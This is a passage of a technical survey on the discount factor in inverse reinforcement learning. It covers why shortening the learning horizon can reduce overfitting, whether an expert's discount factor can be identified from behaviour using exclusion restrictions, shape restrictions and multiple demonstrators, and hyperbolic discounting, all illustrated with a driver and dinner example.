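An observer who knows the demonstrator's γ can still choose a smaller γ̂. Xu and colleagues find that this often produces a better copy of the expert, especially when demonstrations are scarce. The horizon an algorithm uses to infer the reward, called the learning horizon, then becomes a setting to tune.

### Discounting as protection against overfitting

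The idea that a shorter horizon can help comes from ordinary planning, where the reward is known. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that when a planner has to estimate its model of the environment from data, a shorter horizon can give a better policy than the true one. Planners often shorten the horizon to save computing time and expect somewhat worse plans in return, which is what happens when the model is exact.

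A shorter horizon can give better results because it reduces overfitting, in which a flexible method fits the noise in a small sample along with the real pattern. A planner that looks 100 steps ahead chooses among many policies, some of which look good only because of errors in the estimated model. A short horizon rules out many of these policies.

Statisticians usually reduce overfitting with regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated answers. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for several common learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a particular penalty. In their experiments, the benefit depended strongly on the data, including its amount and distribution.

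### The bound

Xu and colleagues carry the argument over to inverse reinforcement learning, where the unknown is the reward. They assume an expert who always takes the same optimal action in a given state, and an observer who records N pairs of states and actions. The algorithm infers a reward function R̂ using γ̂, then computes the best policy for R̂, again using γ̂. Their Theorem 4.1 limits how much return this policy loses compared with the expert's, under the true reward and the true γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

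2R_max/(1−γ̂)² · √(ln(|S||Π|/δ) / 2N) + R_max · (γ−γ̂)/((1−γ)(1−γ̂))

Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal at γ̂ for some permitted reward function.

The square-root term is the estimation error, which comes from limited data. It grows with γ̂ because errors in the reward add up over the learning horizon and because |Π| may also grow. The rest is the optimisation error, which comes from planning with too short a horizon. It simplifies to R_max times the difference between the two horizons, 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ̂), so each step cut from the horizon adds R_max to the bound.

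Suppose there are 100 states with nine actions each, the true γ is 0.99, R_max is 1 and δ is 0.05. The table shows the bound for a million observations, counting all 9¹⁰⁰ policies at every γ̂.

| γ̂ | Learning horizon | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 98 | 98.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.1 | 90 | 92.1 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 13.3 | 75 | 88.3 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 53.3 | 50 | 103.3 |
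| 0.99 | 100 | 213.2 | 0 | 213.2 |

The total is smallest at a horizon of about 25 steps, a quarter of the true one. But no policy can lose more than 100, so even the smallest total guarantees very little. After about 760 random observations, the observer has probably seen the expert act in all 100 states and could copy the expert perfectly.

The γ̂ that minimizes the bound also need not minimize the error. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents trained by imitation, and cautions that its results describe the guarantee, not the true error.

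### Does the number of possible policies grow?

Xu and colleagues describe γ̂ as controlling the complexity of the set of possible policies. They consider reward functions for which one action in each state has the highest immediate reward. At γ̂ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so the agent always takes that action. Only one policy is then possible, provided the best immediate action in each state is the same under every reward function considered. If it could vary, every policy would be possible even at γ̂ = 0.

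For example, suppose an observer knows only that going straight home gives the driver more immediate reward than driving to the shop. At γ̂ = 0, going home must be optimal. When γ̂ is above 0, a good enough dinner can make the detour better, so either policy could be optimal.

For γ̂ close to 1, they construct an environment in which at least (|A|−1)^(|S|−1) · |S| policies are possible, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 100 states and nine actions, that is about 10⁹¹ of 10⁹⁵ policies, or one in 10,000. The bound, however, depends on the logarithm of the number of possible policies, which is 96 percent of its maximum.

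They conclude that complexity rises steeply with γ̂, but under their condition the whole increase happens as soon as γ̂ rises above 0. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ, with value function V. Adding (γ/γ̂ − 1)V(s) to the reward for every action in state s makes the same policy optimal at γ̂. All the actions in a state receive the same addition, so the action with the highest immediate reward doesn't change. Any policy that can be optimal under their condition at 0.99 can therefore also be optimal under it at 0.01. In the driver example, a smaller γ̂ only requires a larger reward for dinner.

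The number of policies can grow gradually with γ̂ if later rewards can exceed immediate ones only by a limited amount. If going straight home gives 3 more immediately and dinner is worth at most 10, the detour can be best only when γ̂ is above 0.3. If the reward were two steps away, γ̂ would have to be above about 0.55. A short horizon needs some such limit to prevent overfitting in the way Xu and colleagues describe.

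The derivation of the estimation error has other gaps. In the theorem, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the calculation in the appendix gives a quantity that grows with √N. This quantity measures how often the estimated policy takes actions the expert never takes. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the quantity is always zero, because the observer records only the expert's own actions. The derivation also omits the main difficulty, which is what to do in states where nobody has seen the expert act. The case for a shorter horizon therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

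### The experiments

Xu and colleagues used four kinds of simulated grid. Every state had nine actions, and moves went astray 10 percent of the time.

| Task | Size | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at an object, depending on its colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1, −1 or 0, depending on which colours are nearby |

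The experiments tested two algorithms. The first was Ng and Russell's linear-programming method, which looks for a reward function that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives. In those tests, the expert's γ was 0.99. The second was a maximum-entropy method without discounting, tested with an expert whose true horizon was 20 steps. The score was the number of states in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert's.

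With limited data, lengthening the horizon generally reduced the number of wrong actions at first, because the algorithm could infer what to do in unobserved states from what the expert did in nearby ones. Beyond some point, the number rose sharply. The best horizon was shorter than the true one in all four tasks, for both algorithms and every amount of data.

With plentiful data, the linear-programming method made few errors even at very low γ̂, because it could match the expert's actions one state at a time. The maximum-entropy method still needed a somewhat longer horizon, because its reward was a weighted sum of a few features and could not be adjusted to match each action separately.

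The best γ̂ was high when data was very scarce, fell as the amount of data grew, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues explain that with almost no data, the policy is poor whatever the horizon, so extrapolating to unobserved states matters most, while with a moderate amount, avoiding overfitting matters more. The bound doesn't predict the initial fall, because more data reduces only its estimation error term, which should favour longer horizons.

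In practice the best γ̂ isn't known in advance, so they chose it by cross-validation. They fitted a reward with each of 20 randomly drawn values of γ̂, using 80 percent of the data, and kept the value that best predicted the expert's actions in the other 20 percent. Averaged over 10 environments per task, the result was almost as good as when they chose γ̂ by checking against the expert's actions in every state, and clearly better than when they used the true γ.

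Several features of the experiments favoured short horizons. On a 10 × 10 grid, no two cells are more than 18 steps apart, so an expert with a horizon of 100 steps seldom needs most of it. A much shorter horizon does little harm here, but it could do a lot in a task with distant rewards. The 20 candidate discount factors were also spread evenly between 0 and 0.99, so on average only one was above 0.94, the range that covers horizons from about 17 to 100 steps. None was above the true γ, so cross-validation could not have selected a horizon longer than the true one.

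Another problem with the maximum-entropy comparison is that some of the improvement may come from better data. To keep the total amount of data the same, Xu and colleagues collected more trajectories when the horizon was shorter, each from a new random starting state. With 100 recorded steps, a horizon of 5 gives 20 trajectories and a horizon of 20 gives only 5. Since long trajectories tend to end up around the same goals, the short ones probably covered more of the grid.

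Counting wrong actions also treats a harmless difference, such as taking another equally short route, the same as a costly mistake.

### Why the results do not contradict the impossibility theorem

Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong, yet Xu and colleagues recommend making such an error deliberately. Both can be right because they use the inferred reward differently. Skalse and Abate compare how the inferred and true rewards rank policies at the same γₑ. Xu and colleagues always pair R̂ with the γ̂ used to fit it and check whether the resulting policy matches the expert's.

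Mistakes in the reward can cancel out in this kind of test. The observer who assumed γ̂ = 0.5 wrongly concluded that the patient driver likes going to the shop, but a driver who plans with that reward and the same γ̂ still goes there, so none of the actions are wrong.

A short horizon can therefore improve imitation without improving the estimate of the expert's reward. Xu and colleagues say that it helps the learned reward generalise to unseen states, but they test this only by evaluating the resulting policy in the environment where the expert acted. They never compare the learned reward with the true one.

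The bound and the impossibility theorem also concern different members of the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions that fit the behaviour. The bound relies on one member being close to the true reward, while the theorem relies on one being far from it. The same set can contain both, and the algorithm's selection rule determines which one it returns.

When γ̂ is wrong, though, the set may not contain any reward function close to the true one. At γ̂ = 0.5, the patient driver's true rewards make going straight home the best choice, so they don't fit a driver who goes to the shop. Every reward function that fits is wrong by at least a third for some transition, however many trips the observer records. The proof doesn't account for this because one step inverts a matrix that is not square and so has no inverse.

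### Planning a few steps at a time

Other researchers have shortened the horizon mainly to save computing time. A receding-horizon planner finds the best plan for the next few steps, takes the first step, and plans again. MacGlashan and Littman (2015), in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, searched for a reward function that makes such a planner behave like the expert. This amounts to copying actions directly when the horizon is zero and to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning when it is unlimited.

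In one test, an agent learned from four demonstrated routes across a 30 × 30 grid with obstacles. It then had to reach the goal from two new starting points and from a familiar starting point after the goal had moved. The table shows how many obstacles it hit.

| Horizon | New start 1 | New start 2 | Moved goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never arrived | never arrived | never arrived | 0.40 s |
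| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

Looking only one step ahead was enough to reach the goal, but the longest horizon gave the best routes. The comparison is partly confounded because the agents with short horizons also used distances to nearby objects as reward features. In a spacecraft-landing game with a difficult starting position, the agent needed 242 steps with a horizon of 1 and 72 with a horizon of 5, while training time rose from 1.7 to 29.5 seconds.

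A shorter horizon did better in one case, where a car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. After a good demonstration, the agent escaped in 107 steps with a horizon of zero and in 139 with a horizon of 4. MacGlashan and Littman suggest that the human demonstrator had reversed too far, and that the agents with longer horizons tried to copy this mistake. After a poor demonstration, which left out the rocking, the agent never escaped with a horizon of zero but did with a horizon of 1.

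They also plotted the reward learned on the grid with a horizon of 6. The true reward was zero almost everywhere, with a reward at the goal and penalties at obstacles. The learned reward instead sloped smoothly towards the goal, like the true value function. This is the bias from a wrong discount factor in an extreme form. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, setting γ̂ = 0 in the earlier formula gives

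R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V\*(s′)] = Q\*(s, a)

All future value becomes part of the immediate reward, so the patient driver appears to get 2.6 from the drive to the shop itself. This reward is useful for guiding a short-sighted planner, but it makes the expert seem to enjoy every step towards the goal.

Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach to simulated robots and a racing game. Without noise, their method performed about as well as the best competitor on most tasks. When random errors disturbed the controls, it did much better on several tasks. With a high level of noise, it earned 96 percent of the expert's return on a one-legged hopping robot, compared with 43 percent for the competitor. They attribute this advantage to modelling the noise explicitly, so the result isn't evidence about the horizon.

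They varied the horizon separately on the same robot, in a task lasting 1,000 steps.

| Horizon | Final score | Simulated steps needed to level off above 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | never did |
| 20 | 3,072 | under 1 million |
| 100 | 3,083 | over 10 million |

Shortening the horizon from 100 steps to 20 reduced training by at least nine-tenths and lowered the score by less than half a percent, but shortening it to 5 lowered the score by almost two-thirds. Xu, Gao and Hsu warn that the learned reward may depend on the planner used to learn it, and leave open whether it would work with a different one.

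### Route choice on Google Maps

The Google Maps study mentioned at the start of this report is the largest test of a limited horizon on real people. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred travellers' preferences on a road network with 200 million states. The maximum-entropy method considers every possible route to the destination, which takes a lot of computation. Their method does this only for the first H steps, then assumes that the traveller follows the single best route.

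The Google Maps method's horizon, H, is a different kind from the others in this section. MacGlashan and Littman ignore all rewards beyond the horizon, while the Google Maps method counts every reward up to the destination, without discounting. H therefore sets how far ahead the traveller's choices are treated as random and is unrelated to patience. An unlimited H gives the maximum-entropy model, and H = 1 gives Boltzmann rationality. According to the documentation of econirl's *RHIP*, a software version of the method, changing the horizon changes the assumed behavioural model and does not by itself help to identify the reward.

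H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than the maximum-entropy method, although an average car trip in the data covers about 100 road segments. Barnes and colleagues suspect that it describes people better, because travellers may compare all the nearby options and use a rough estimate for the rest of the trip. If so, H = 10 did well because it was closer to how travellers actually plan, which is the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found.

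The gain in accuracy was also tiny. In nine test cities, the method predicted 50.30 percent of car routes exactly, compared with 50.07 percent for the best alternative form of inverse reinforcement learning. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the figures were 55.64 and 55.46 percent. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.122, so neither difference is significant at the 5 percent level. The improvements of 16 and 24 percent are relative to a hand-tuned system that uses travel time and penalties for things like U-turns. Nearly all of that gain came from learning the reward from people's trips rather than from the choice of horizon.

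## Can the discount factor be learned from the behaviour itself?

Xu and colleagues chose γ̂ by how well the resulting policy predicted the expert's actions, so it may not match the expert's own γ. Finding the expert's γ is harder, and impossible without further assumptions.

### Every discount factor fits every policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions that fit a maximum causal entropy demonstrator. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, any γ̂ below 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then π is exactly the policy that the model predicts for the reward

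R̂(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ̂E[v(s′)]

With v = 0, this is the log-probability reward described earlier, which fits at any discount factor because its soft value is 0 in every state. The terms containing v are potential shaping with γ̂ and the potential −v. They change the soft value from 0 to v(s) but not the behaviour, so the reward still fits π for any γ̂.

For a given γ̂, only potential shaping and S′-redistribution leave the behaviour unchanged, so every reward function that fits has this form in expectation. With 100 states and nine actions, a reward function has 900 numbers. The behaviour determines only 800 independent ones, because the nine probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 100 are the values of v, and the observer can choose both these and γ̂ freely.

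For the driver who shops on 65 percent of evenings, let v be 4 at the shop, 0 at home and about 3.04 at work, with α = 1. The formula gives a reward of 2 for going straight home, 4 for coming home with dinner, and 2.6 − 4γ̂ for driving to the shop. The same behaviour therefore fits a driver who dislikes the trip to the shop (−1, with γ̂ = 0.9), doesn't mind it (0, with γ̂ = 0.65) or enjoys it (2.6, with γ̂ = 0).

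Restricting the reward to depend only on the current state doesn't identify the discount factor either, although it can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. As before, adding (γ/γ̂ − 1)V(s) to the reward keeps the policy optimal at a different discount factor γ̂. Here V is the soft value function, and the added term depends only on the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* uses a similar construction for rewards that depend on the state the agent arrives in. A researcher who watches one demonstrator and assumes a state-only reward may therefore get a unique reward for each γ̂, with no way to choose among them.

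### The economists' version

Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that choices alone are not enough to identify the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models, the economists' counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning.

Their result holds even if the observer knows the reward for one anchor action in every state. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give a short derivation. Suppose the anchor action's reward is always 0, and α = 1. Setting R̂ to 0 for that action in the formula above gives

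v(s) = −log π(anchor | s) + γ̂E[v(s′)]

where the expectation assumes that the person takes the anchor action. For any γ̂, this equation has exactly one solution v, and v then fixes the rewards for all the other actions. Anchoring therefore removes the freedom in v but leaves γ̂ free. Since the model can fit any choices with any discount factor, a perfect fit is no evidence that γ̂ is right.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) reports that most studies fix the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values.

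### Changing the future but not the present

An observer can look for something that changes what happens later without changing the immediate reward, and use it to separate the discount factor from the reward function. Abbring and Daljord call this an exclusion restriction. In its simplest form, it assumes that an action has the same immediate reward in two states but leads to different futures. Equating the two expressions for that reward gives an equation with γ as the only unknown.

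The roadworks from an earlier example, which delay dinner by one step on some evenings, can serve this purpose. Suppose the observer knows that going straight home is worth 2 and dinner is worth 4, but knows neither γ nor the reward d for driving to the shop. The exclusion restriction is that d is the same with or without roadworks. The detour is then worth d + 4γ on ordinary evenings and d + 4γ² when there are roadworks.

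The driver stops at the shop on 65 percent of ordinary evenings and 56 percent of evenings with roadworks. With α = 1, these rates mean that the roadworks lower the value of the detour by 0.36, so

4γ − 4γ² = 0.36

This equation has two solutions, γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. A patient driver (γ = 0.9) cares about dinner but doesn't much mind waiting for it, while a very impatient driver (γ = 0.1) minds waiting but hardly cares about dinner in the first place, so the delay matters equally little to both. With γ = 0.1, d would be 2.2, meaning that the driver shops because the trip itself is fun.

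Abbring and Daljord prove that this can happen in general. In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both satisfy the restriction and fit the data perfectly. Ignoring values very close to 1, an exclusion restriction normally leaves a finite number of possible discount factors. The main exception is when the change in the future doesn't affect the person's choices under any discount factor.

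In some problems, the equation has at most one solution for γ. One example comes from Rust's well-known study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a bus fleet and had to decide when to replace the engines. Replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero, whatever it was before, which makes the equation linear in γ. But the exclusion restriction would require a bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable.

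A known end date can also help identify γ. In the last period, with no future to consider, choices depend only on immediate rewards. Choices in the second-to-last period then show how much the person cares about the last one. If the rewards are the same in both periods, at most one value of γ can explain the choices in both.

### More restrictions and more data

A second exclusion restriction can often rule out the wrong solutions. If longer roadworks add two steps instead of one, a driver with γ = 0.9 stops at the shop 48 percent of the time, but one with γ = 0.1 still stops 55 percent of the time.

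With all three kinds of evening, the observer can work out γ without knowing what dinner is worth. The first extra step lowers the value of the detour by 0.36, and the second lowers it by another 0.324. Each step's loss is γ times the previous one, so γ = 0.324/0.36 = 0.9.

Estimating γ without knowing the value of dinner takes far more data, however. If the observer knows that dinner is worth 4 and can rule out the low solution, 1,000 evenings of each of the first two kinds give an estimate of γ with a standard error of about 0.03, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly 8 to 14 steps. Without knowing the value of dinner, the observer would need about 200,000 evenings of each of the three kinds for the same precision.

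Abbring and Daljord show how sampling error can mislead in a simulated example where the true discount factor is 0.90. With exact choice probabilities, one restriction allows 0.17 and 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. With a finite sample, the solutions move to 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. This seems to favour a low value, because the two low solutions are closer together than the two high ones. They therefore recommend reporting every discount factor consistent with the data, which in this example means 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

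### When an exclusion restriction is false

Several studies of real behaviour rely on this kind of reasoning. Rossi (2018) studied a petrol loyalty scheme in which customers bought more often as they approached a reward. If a tank of petrol is worth the same however many points the customer has, the acceleration reflects discounting, because customers discount the reward less as it gets closer. But if customers also enjoy watching their points add up, some of the acceleration comes from that enjoyment.

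Finkelstein and colleagues (2015) used a gap in American drug insurance. Patients paid 25 percent of their drug costs until their total spending for the year reached $2,510, then paid the full cost until it reached $5,726. Late in the year, a forward-looking patient close to the first threshold would cut back before reaching it, while a completely short-sighted one would wait until the price rose. This comparison assumes that a given prescription is worth the same to patients at different levels of spending, which would be false if those who had spent more were also sicker.

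A false restriction can go unnoticed because the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly. Suppose the roadworks also make the drive to the shop more unpleasant, lowering its reward by 0.2. The value of the detour then falls by 0.56 instead of 0.36. An observer who attributes the whole fall to the delay gets γ = 0.83 (or 0.17). The estimate of 0.83 implies a horizon of about 6 steps, when the driver's true horizon is 10.

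The observer can sometimes detect the mistake from the data. Since 4γ(1 − γ) is never more than 1, no discount factor could explain a fall of 1.2, and the observer would know that some assumption was wrong. Abbring and Daljord recommend testing the restriction by checking whether the equation has a solution between 0 and 1, although passing the test doesn't prove the restriction true.

Even many restrictions may not reveal an error. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and dinner gets cold in traffic, losing 5 percent of its value with every extra step. Each step then multiplies the remaining value by 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. An observer who ignores the cooling infers γ = 0.855 from the first two delays, and every longer delay is consistent with that estimate.

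All these methods also assume a particular distribution for the factors the observer cannot see. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that any discount factor between 0 and 1 remains possible if that distribution is almost unrestricted, even if the observer knows the general form of the reward function.

### Assumptions about the shape of the reward

Economic theory often restricts how rewards change with circumstances, even when it doesn't imply that two rewards are equal. For example, a firm's profit should not fall when demand rises, and each additional unit of a good may be worth less than the one before. Hao and colleagues use such shape restrictions to learn γ.

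Suppose a second shop is twice as far from work as the first and sells a better dinner, worth 6 instead of 4, but each drive still takes one step. The true rewards for driving to the two shops are −1 and −2, so the detours are worth 2.6 and 3.4 to a driver with γ = 0.9. An observer who knows the value of each dinner and assumes a discount factor of γ̂ infers rewards of 2.6 − 4γ̂ for driving to the near shop and 3.4 − 6γ̂ for driving to the far one.

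Monotonicity is the assumption that a longer drive is never more pleasant than a shorter one. It requires 3.4 − 6γ̂ to be at most 2.6 − 4γ̂, so γ̂ must be at least 0.4. If the observer makes the stronger assumption that a drive twice as long is exactly twice as unpleasant, then

3.4 − 6γ̂ = 2(2.6 − 4γ̂)

and the only solution is γ̂ = 0.9. This second assumption is a case of homogeneity, which means that multiplying a quantity by some factor multiplies the reward by a fixed power of that factor.

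The stronger assumption is also riskier. If the true reward for the long drive is −1.8 instead of −2, the equation gives γ̂ = 0.8, which halves the horizon. If the true reward is −2.4, the equation gives 1.1, which is impossible, so the error can be detected. Monotonicity holds in both cases, and the range it gives always includes 0.9.

The general method works the same way. For each γ̂, the behaviour leaves one free number per state, the value v(s). With J states, J suitable equations fix these numbers, and each additional equation becomes a polynomial in γ̂ of degree at most J. Hao and colleagues prove that this polynomial always has a root at 1, which the model excludes, so at most J − 1 possible discount factors remain unless the polynomial is zero everywhere. Inequalities such as monotonicity and concavity (diminishing returns) usually give a range of discount factors instead.

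In a simulated model of firms entering a market, with a true discount factor of 0.95, homogeneity alone was enough to recover the exact value. Monotonicity, concavity and the other inequalities together gave a range of 0.939 to 0.972, or a horizon of 16 to 36 steps. These results use exact choice probabilities, so they don't include sampling error.

Hao and colleagues also applied the method to farmers in Story County, Iowa, using satellite data on 583,390 plots from 2012 to 2023. Planting corn two years in a row brings in revenue now but depletes the soil, whereas soybeans add nitrogen that benefits the next crop, so the choice depends partly on how much a farmer cares about later harvests. For one group of fields, where corn followed corn about 40 percent of the time, the researchers assumed only that payoffs are monotonic in an index of market profitability. They obtained a discount factor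 between 0.681 and 0.848 per year, a horizon of about three to seven years. The whole range is below the values economists usually assume.

The estimate also depends on how Hao and colleagues grouped the fields. The pooled data clearly violated the assumption that only last year's crop and current market conditions matter, probably because soils and owners differ. They therefore sorted the fields into types and assumed that all fields of a type share one payoff function and one discount factor.

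Learning γ isn't always enough to learn the reward. In another of their market-entry models, the researchers could recover the discount factor, but they needed further assumptions to recover the firm's fixed costs, its entry costs and what it would get for its assets if it left the market.

Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms already make strong assumptions of this kind, because they build the reward from a few features. If 900 rewards are built from five features, they must satisfy 895 equations, which may be enough to determine γ. Abbring and Daljord caution that it is then unclear how much of the estimate comes from the behaviour and how much from a formula chosen for convenience. Giwa and Lee (2021) have also worked on estimating γ within inverse reinforcement learning.

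### Two demonstrators with known discount factors

Instead of restricting the reward, an observer can watch people who want the same thing but differ in patience. Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators with the same reward function and known discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Each one's behaviour determines the reward up to an unknown value function, so

α log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E[v₁(s′)] = α log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E[v₂(s′)]

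Each state has one such equation per action but only two unknowns. If the actions have varied enough consequences, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. The same argument works for demonstrators in two different environments, where the expectations on the two sides of each equation use different transition probabilities.

Suppose a patient driver with γ = 0.9 and a hurried driver with γ = 0.5 have the same tastes. Their behaviour shows that the detour is worth 2.6 to the patient driver and 1 to the hurried one. If the observer knows both discount factors and that going straight home is worth 2, they can solve d + 0.9D = 2.6 and d + 0.5D = 1 to get the true rewards, d = −1 for the drive and D = 4 for dinner.

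If the observer thinks the discount factors are 0.8 and 0.6, there is still only one answer and it still fits both drivers perfectly, but dinner is worth 8 and the drive −3.8. The assumed gap between the discount factors is half the true one, so dinner has to be worth twice as much to explain the same difference in behaviour.

The two demonstrators' discount factors also need to be quite different. Cao and colleagues note that some sets of equations greatly magnify errors in the estimated policies. An error of 0.04 in the difference between the two detour values changes the inferred value of dinner by 0.1 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 4 when they are 0.90 and 0.89.

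### Several experts with unknown discount factors

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* drops the assumption that the discount factors are known. It presents two algorithms that infer one shared reward function and a separate discount factor for each expert.

The first algorithm assumes that the experts act optimally. It builds on Ng and Russell's linear-programming method, which chooses a reward that makes the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the largest margin. An obvious extension maximises the sum of these margins over all the experts and chooses their discount factors too. In a test with three experts who behaved differently, this gave discount factors of 0, 1 and 1. Two experts with the same reward and discount factor can behave differently only if they are indifferent between their options, so this solution doesn't explain why the two experts with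 a discount factor of 1 differ.

To avoid such degenerate solutions, the new algorithm first finds the states and actions where an expert's choice can be strictly better than the alternative. It then maximizes the smallest of these margins, so that a large margin for one expert cannot offset a tie for another. An outer search tries different combinations of discount factors and solves a linear program for each.

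The second algorithm is for maximum causal entropy experts. When the discount factor is known, researchers often fit this model by maximising the discounted log-likelihood, which sums the log-probabilities of the expert's actions and weights an action t steps from the start by γ̂^t. This doesn't work when γ̂ is unknown, because the log-probabilities are negative and lowering γ̂ can raise the total by giving less weight to later actions, even if the predictions get worse. The algorithm instead checks, for each combination of discount factors, whether a single reward function can reproduce all the experts' behaviour, and penalises combinations that fail.

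The researchers used three small simulated environments with three experts in each, and tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. Only the true combination allowed any reward function to fit the experts' behaviour. With only two experts in the simplest environment, however, every pair of different discount factors allowed exactly one reward function, up to a constant. About 40 percent of these reward functions led to plans that lost more than half of the achievable value in altered environments.

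A third expert helps because it adds an equation for every action in every state, but the only new unknowns are its discount factor and one value per state. This isn't enough if the experts' choices are too simple. Suppose a third driver with γ = 0.7 joins the patient and hurried drivers. The detour is worth 1.8 to this driver, and discount factors of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 fit all three drivers just as well as the true values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Assuming everyone likes dinner, the observer can rank the drivers by patience but can't tell how patient any of them is.

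The algorithms had a similar limitation in practice. They ranked the experts correctly by patience in all three environments, but their estimates of the discount factors were often wrong. The table shows the second algorithm's results for two of the environments. In the first environment, the agent chooses between smaller, more certain rewards and larger, less certain ones. In the second, it walks along a cliff towards a reward and may slip.

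| Environment | True discount factors | Learned discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain rewards | 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0, 0.20, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

In the first environment, the middle expert's horizon is 2 steps, but the algorithm's estimate implies more than 5. Because the algorithm accepts small mismatches, this can happen even though only the true combination fits exactly. The learned reward lost an average of 21 percent of the achievable value in altered versions of this environment, but nothing in altered versions of the cliff. The first algorithm lost less than 4 percent on average in all three environments.

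Both algorithms require the experts to share one reward function. Suppose two drivers both have γ = 0.9, but dinner is worth 4 to one and only about 2.2 to the other. The detour is then worth 2.6 to the first and 1 to the second, as it was for the patient and hurried drivers. An observer who assumes that they value dinner equally will mistake the difference in their rewards for a difference in patience. The researchers' motivating example has the same problem. They suggest that doctors who take intensive-care patients off ventilators sooner have shorter planning horizons, but such doctors might instead be more worried about the harm that ventilators can do.

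## What if the demonstrator does not discount exponentially?

All the methods for learning γ from behaviour assume that the demonstrator has a single γ, but many people don't seem to. Someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The extra wait and the extra money are the same in both cases, so no single discount factor predicts both choices.

### Hyperbolic discounting

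Psychologists often explain such choices with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

A larger k means more impatience. The function d is the discount function, and exponential discounting is the case d(t) = γᵗ.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. Suppose a reward t days away is worth its amount divided by 1 + kt, with k = 1. Then $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. Thirty days earlier, the $110 is worth 110/32 = $3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 = $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

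The first day of delay halves a reward's weight, while the thirty-first day lowers it by about 3 percent. This person resembles an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 when choosing between today and tomorrow, and one with γ = 0.97 when choosing between two consecutive days a month away.

Only exponential discounting rules out such changes of mind. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1/d(1) one step later. The agent would have valued these two rewards at d(n) and d(n+1)/d(1) when looking ahead from n steps earlier. It is indifferent at every earlier step only if d(n+1) = d(1) · d(n) for every n. Since d(0) = 1, this gives d(n) = d(1)ⁿ, which is exponential discounting with γ = d(1).

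Economists have often assumed this consistency. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Koopmans derived exponential discounting in 1960 from the two axioms that people prefer earlier rewards to later ones and that their preferences depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates.

### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

If an agent's preferences change over time, its best policy is no longer obvious. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with an example about a gym.

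The agent can go home, for a reward of 0, or buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1. After buying it, the agent can again go home for 0, or exercise for −16 and enjoy the benefits one step later for 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which beats going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

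A resolute agent acts on the preferences it had at the start. A naive agent makes a new plan at every step based on its current preferences, without foreseeing that it will abandon that plan. A sophisticated agent knows how it will choose later and plans accordingly.

| Agent | Behaviour | Worth, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys a membership and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys a membership and goes home | −1 |
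| Sophisticated | Goes home straight away | 0 |

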